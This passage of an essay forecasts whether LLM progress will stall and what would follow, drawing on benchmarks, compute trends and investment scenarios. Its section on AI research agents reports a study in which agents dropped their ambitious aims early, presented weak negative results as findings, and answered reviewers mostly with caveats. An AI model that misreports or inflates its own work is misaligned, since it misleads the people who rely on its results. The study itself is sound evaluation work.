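Part of the suddenness also comes from test scores not rising evenly with ability. Epoch AI finds that as a model's ECI rises, its expected score on a given test follows an S-curve. On some tests the middle of the curve is so steep that a small gain in general ability takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing most of it. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 0.5%, has an ECI of 155.6, and GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 167. The difference is about 11 points, or about ten months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. The two models came out seven months apart, so general ability rose somewhat faster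 than usual, but far less sharply than the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

The result still weakens any claim that LLMs can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But Byrnes doubts that they can keep building new ideas on other new ideas for years, and a short game doesn't test that.

A later estimate suggests that fast progress has continued. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, so outsiders can't fully check this estimate.

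### What each reading expected

Byrnes and Ruthenis published their forecasts in 2025, and Alexander published his in 2026, so for much of this period the table compares each reading with events that had already happened when it was published. Because LLMs remained the dominant paradigm throughout, the period can show whether they stalled, but not how long it takes to find a replacement or how large a jump the replacement would cause.

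| Reading | What it suggests for 2023–2026 | What happened | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waits and slower progress | Gains shrink or become less frequent unless someone finds a new basic idea | Progress slowed for about 15 months, then became faster than before | Evidence against a stall in these years, but not against a long wait for a new paradigm |
| A stall, then a jump | LLMs level off, or their test scores rise while their general ability improves little; a different method later leaps ahead | LLMs did not level off, and Byrnes withdrew that prediction. The clearest gains were on tasks that are easy to check, as Ruthenis expected. No rival method overtook them | The case for a stall is weaker; the jump remains untested |
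| One method takes over from another | New methods arrive before progress stops for long, and the overall rate stays about the same | Reasoning models followed a mild slowdown, with a jump worth roughly one to three years, and the later trend was faster | The closest fit, although reasoning was an addition to LLMs and progress sped up instead of staying at the old rate |

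## How long a stall would last today, and what would build up meanwhile

LLMs are still improving, so nobody knows how long it would take to find a replacement if they stopped improving. That would depend on how many ideas are missing, who is looking for them and how much AI systems can help. What happened after a replacement was found would depend partly on how much computing power investors had paid for during the stall.

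### What researchers think is missing

Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas". In an interview with Big Technology, he said that, if pushed, he would guess AGI does need them, and that they would probably involve continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, or better long-term reasoning and planning. A system with continual learning would learn all the time, as a person does, instead of only when its developers train the next model.

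Even if he is right, the delay might not be long. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing, a 25% chance that one idea is missing and a 25% chance that two are. If discoveries come once every ten years on average, there is a 72% chance that researchers will have everything they need within ten years.

This assumes that the list is complete. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, objects that Hassabis doesn't seem sure he knows everything that is missing, which makes it hard to justify confidence in an early date.

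Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, but with much bigger computers. Before LeCun left Meta in 2025, he said that scaling LLMs would not be enough for human-level AI.

Besides continual learning, critics often mention learning from few examples. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a driving licence. The model that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, and billions more in simulation, but still makes strange mistakes. If the writer averaged 30 miles an hour, she drove 1,500 miles, so Waymo's model has driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads. This comparison overstates her advantage, because she already had years of practice at seeing and moving,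 and Waymo's model presumably didn't need all those miles to become competent.

### The view that nothing is missing

In *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*, Rodriguez (2026) replies to Sutskever that almost every leading model of 2026 still contains a transformer. Most of the improvements come from what developers have built around it, such as better data, stronger reinforcement learning, memory and tools. He thinks research has returned, but much of it is now large-scale engineering.

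Expert opinion has also moved quickly. Wiblin recounts that Karpathy dismissed AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later.

The limits of RLVR now look less serious than they did to forecasters in 2025. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on LessWrong, warned in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that RLVR might only bring out abilities that a pretrained model already had. He cited a study that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with RLVR did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. RLVR therefore seemed to make models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. LLMs have since produced new results in mathematics, so any limit on RLVR must be well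 above what models could do in 2025.

Present methods might also offer a slow substitute for continual learning. The post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* suggests that AI systems could write training tasks for whatever they do badly, and a lab would then train the next model on them. Each round would take weeks or months. The resulting system would learn far more slowly than it could think, but according to the post, it could still be general enough to count as AGI.

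The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic treats a stall as one of three possible futures and considers it unlikely because its measurements show no flattening. Those measurements are good evidence that a stall hasn't begun, but weaker evidence about the next five years, because progress that follows an S-curve shows no flattening at its midpoint either.

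### Who is looking for a replacement

LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion and has no plans to earn revenue. Its approach comes from JEPA, a design that compresses what it observes into a more abstract description, without the unimportant detail, and makes predictions about that description, whereas an LLM predicts the next piece of text. LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version developed at Meta, learned to move objects it had never seen.

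David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build AI that learns entirely from its own experience, as AlphaZero did. The company has no product, and Transformer expects it won't have one for some time. AlphaZero shows that the approach can work in games with exact rules and a clear winner, but most human work has neither.

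Other companies are working on world models, which predict how a scene will change when someone acts in it. World Labs has raised $1 billion and Odyssey $310 million. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's world models to GPT-2. Four years separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, so similar progress in world models might take until about 2030. World models also need video of everyday tasks, which is much harder to collect than text. Some start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook or do laundry.

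Unreasonable Labs, which has raised $13.5 million, combines LLMs with explicit networks of concepts. Its system proposed a strong, light material modelled on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar, so the example doesn't show that the new approach can do anything an LLM can't.

None of these companies has shown a system that rivals LLMs at general work. Together the five have raised about $3.3 billion. Nesov estimates that a leading training system of 2024, with 100,000 chips, cost $4–5 billion, and that one planned for 2026 would cost $22–28 billion. The start-ups can afford many experiments, but if one of them found a method that needed enormous scale, it would probably have to use someone else's data centre.

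The large laboratories are also looking for new paradigms. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. Alexander expects the laboratories to leave new paradigms alone until LLMs stop improving, but that now looks too simple. Their search makes a short stall more likely, since some of the early work will be finished before anyone urgently needs it.

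### Harder ideas and growing effort

A field can spend more on research every year and still make no faster progress if each new idea is harder to find than the last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard formula from economics to describe this:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and E is the computation available for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If both exponents are 1, then once algorithms have become ten times as efficient, researchers need ten times as much computation to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

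So if E stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. One reply to *Slowdown After 2028* gives a low-confidence guess that if companies stopped adding chips and staff today, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years. Under the formula, it would fall to a third of its original level four to six years after the freeze. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms now become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Starting from that rate, ten years of frozen effort would make them roughly 90 to 250 times as efficient, compared with 276,000 times if the present rate continued.

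In an extended version of the formula, a growing number of researchers can partly make up for slower growth in computation. But the formula describes a steady flow of improvements, and it can't predict when someone will find a new paradigm. It may also underestimate progress after one is found. A new paradigm usually comes with many easy improvements that nobody has tried, so ideas could become easier to find again for a while.

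### Whether AI systems can shorten the search

AI companies report that their models already do a lot of research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reports 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

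Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement by comparing the next step a researcher chose during a work session with the step its best model would have chosen. According to a summary by gentic.news, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a poll of 130 people, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model multiplied their output by about four.

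These are the company's own figures, and a next step is a small decision within a project that someone else has chosen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects. The team took the research questions from two unpublished papers, so that the answers were not on the web, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

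The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

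Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance and found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

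AI has done better on other tests, but they are less informative about open-ended research. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task in which a program can score every attempt. AI-written papers have also passed blind peer review, but as Kirgis and colleagues note, developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

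Finding a new paradigm is harder than the projects these agents failed, because nobody supplies the question. The agents could still help a lot if most of the wait is spent building and testing ideas that people have already proposed. Suppose a discovery takes ten years on average, with four years to think of the idea and six to make it work. If agents make the second stage ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.6 years. If thinking of the idea instead takes nine of the ten years, the total falls only to 9.1. Alexander, who thinks the replacement for LLMs is probably among existing proposals, should therefore expect much more help from AI than Benson-Tilsen, who thinks the main shortage is original thought.

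Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. Human review has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Computation might also limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments limit progress much more than researchers' time does. If so, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues that LLM-based researchers would think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but acquire deep new skills only when a laboratory trained the next model. It concludes that they might be no faster than people at finding a new paradigm, and that a wait until the 2040s is "not too unlikely".

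The same post argues that the wait must end eventually. In its scenario, AI systems run factories where robots build more robots. If that industry doubled every year for ten years, it could produce about 1,000 times as much computing hardware, and each round of training would be correspondingly faster. The post predicts that AI systems will make the missing discoveries by 2050 at the latest, unless a ban or a disaster intervenes. This depends on LLMs becoming general enough to run an industrial economy, which people who expect a stall doubt. One commenter also thought such a long stall was implausible because it would be longer than any in the history of computing.

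Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, says that even if scaling doesn't solve continual learning directly, it might produce an AI researcher that does. He told the publication Transformer that he doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks LLMs will struggle to move beyond the paradigm that produced them.

### How long computing power can keep growing

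The computation used in the largest training runs has grown so fast partly because companies have spent more every year. Nesov calculated in 2025 that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. At that pace, one system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible without a huge commercial success.

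Training systems were on course to become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. One forecaster expected growth to slow to 1.4-fold a year once budgets stopped rising, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Others found this too gloomy. One commenter expected growth of 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep making more chips and chip designers would have to accept lower profits. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Another agreed with Nesov about the slowdown but expected it to take two or three years to affect AI progress, as companies learned to make better use of the chips they had.

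Commercial success wouldn't remove the problem, because each further step costs far more than the last. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, Nesov put the slowdown somewhere between 2028 and 2034 even if AI companies earn much more than expected. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he later estimated that the largest pretraining runs would grow from 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, or about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year after that. He also expects the 2031 model to need about 15 times as much text as developers will have, so some of its extra computation would be less useful.

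Construction times could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. If OpenAI kept growing at its past rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by about 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035. Some companies build much faster, however, and xAI finished a data centre with more than 100,000 chips in 122 days.

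To find out how a slowdown would affect AI progress, Whitfill and colleagues combined their formula with METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. They concluded that each doubling of computation multiplies task length by the same factor, so if computation takes twice as long to double, task length does too. They checked one part of this on two families of models, each built with the same methods at different sizes. It held fairly well, though they don't consider the test decisive.

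They then used OpenAI's own spending plans, under which growth in computation slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts, because more of the progress toward it would have to happen after the slowdown. Task lengths have since grown faster than the trend they used, so these dates may be too late, but the proportional delays could still be right. If growth in computation fell from Nesov's 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, a doubling time of seven months would become 26 months.

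So progress could slow down around 2030 even if LLMs never reach a limit and nobody runs out of ideas. Outsiders might find it hard to tell this slowdown from one caused by LLMs reaching a limit. But cheaper chips would help with a shortage of computing power, whereas getting past a limit of LLMs would take a new idea.

### If investors keep paying

Investors might keep buying chips through a stall because LLMs would still be useful. If models stopped improving tomorrow, companies would keep finding uses for them for years. The chips that run LLMs could later train other kinds of AI. A comment under *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* puts spending on AI data centre construction at about a trillion dollars a year. Even if spending stayed level, each year's money would buy more computing power than the last.

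The methods AMI Labs and Ineffable are pursuing could probably run on this hardware almost immediately, since both rely on neural networks. But training a world model might be delayed until millions of hours of video were available, even if the data centres were ready.

Continued spending would also shorten the stall, since researchers could run more experiments, including more at the large scale where some improvements first become visible. It would help less if laboratories spent nearly all the money on serving customers and refining LLMs.

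### If investors withdraw

Epoch AI expects investors to increase their spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before each step. A stall would give them a reason to stop, as funders did in the two AI winters. Laboratories would then have fewer chips for experiments, and start-ups with no revenue would be among the first to run out of money.

Existing chips would also age. If operators have bought the same number of chips each year and retire them after five years, their stock shrinks by a fifth of its original size each year once they stop buying. An overhang built during a boom could therefore disappear within five years.

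Only a severe collapse would do that, though. When the same money buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, a permanent 50% cut in spending sets annual purchases back by only about two years, and a 90% cut by about seven. Long construction times also delay the effect of a cut. A very large data centre ordered just before a stall would open two or three years into it, even if demand had fallen.

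A collapse in funding could even help some researchers, because unwanted chips would be cheap to rent and engineers who had spent years improving LLMs would be free to try something else. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming card is enough, the people looking for his method need very little money, and a collapse would hardly delay them. It would do much more to delay a method whose advantage appears only in very large training runs.

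### How spending changes the odds

To estimate roughly how much the investors' decision might matter, suppose LLMs stop improving completely and one discovery is missing. That discovery, when it comes, multiplies effective compute by 1,300, about as much as the transformer would have if researchers had not found it until 2023. Before the stall, effective compute was growing 15-fold a year.

If investors keep paying, computation grows 2.2-fold a year, as Nesov expects for 2028 to 2031, and the discovery takes five years on average. If they withdraw, computation grows 1.4-fold a year and the discovery takes ten years on average. Both averages are invented. The last column of the table shows what happens if investors keep paying but their money doesn't speed up the search.

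| Outcome | Investors keep paying, 5-year average wait | Investors withdraw, 10-year average wait | Investors keep paying, 10-year average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting stall: no discovery within ten years | 14% | 37% | 37% |
| Partial recovery: a discovery that leaves AI below the old trend | 34% | 37% | 32% |
| Catch-up: from the old trend to two years ahead | 36% | 19% | 22% |
| Overshoot: at least two years ahead | 17% | 7% | 9% |

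If continued spending leaves the average wait at ten years, it raises the chance of an overshoot only from 7% to 9% and doesn't change the chance of a lasting stall. If it cuts the average wait to five years, the chance of an overshoot rises to 17% and the chance of a lasting stall falls to 14%. So in this model, spending matters mainly if it helps people find the idea sooner. The extra chips alone make little difference because the old trend rises much faster than computation does.

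For the same reason, every overshoot in the table comes after a wait of less than a year. A discovery of this size returns AI to the old trend only if it arrives within 3.7 years if investors keep paying, or within 3.0 years if they withdraw. A gain that grows with scale, as the transformer's does, would help only a little, because it would rise by about 30% a year while the gap grew nearly sevenfold a year.

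If the method is as efficient as Byrnes expects, almost any discovery would lead to an overshoot, and the investors' decision would mainly affect the timing.

The calculation may also overestimate jumps, because it assumes that the whole gain arrives at once. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, one participant gave even odds that the next big change in AI design would only speed up progress, without a sudden jump. If a stall ended this way, AI would at first be below the old trend and might take years to catch up.
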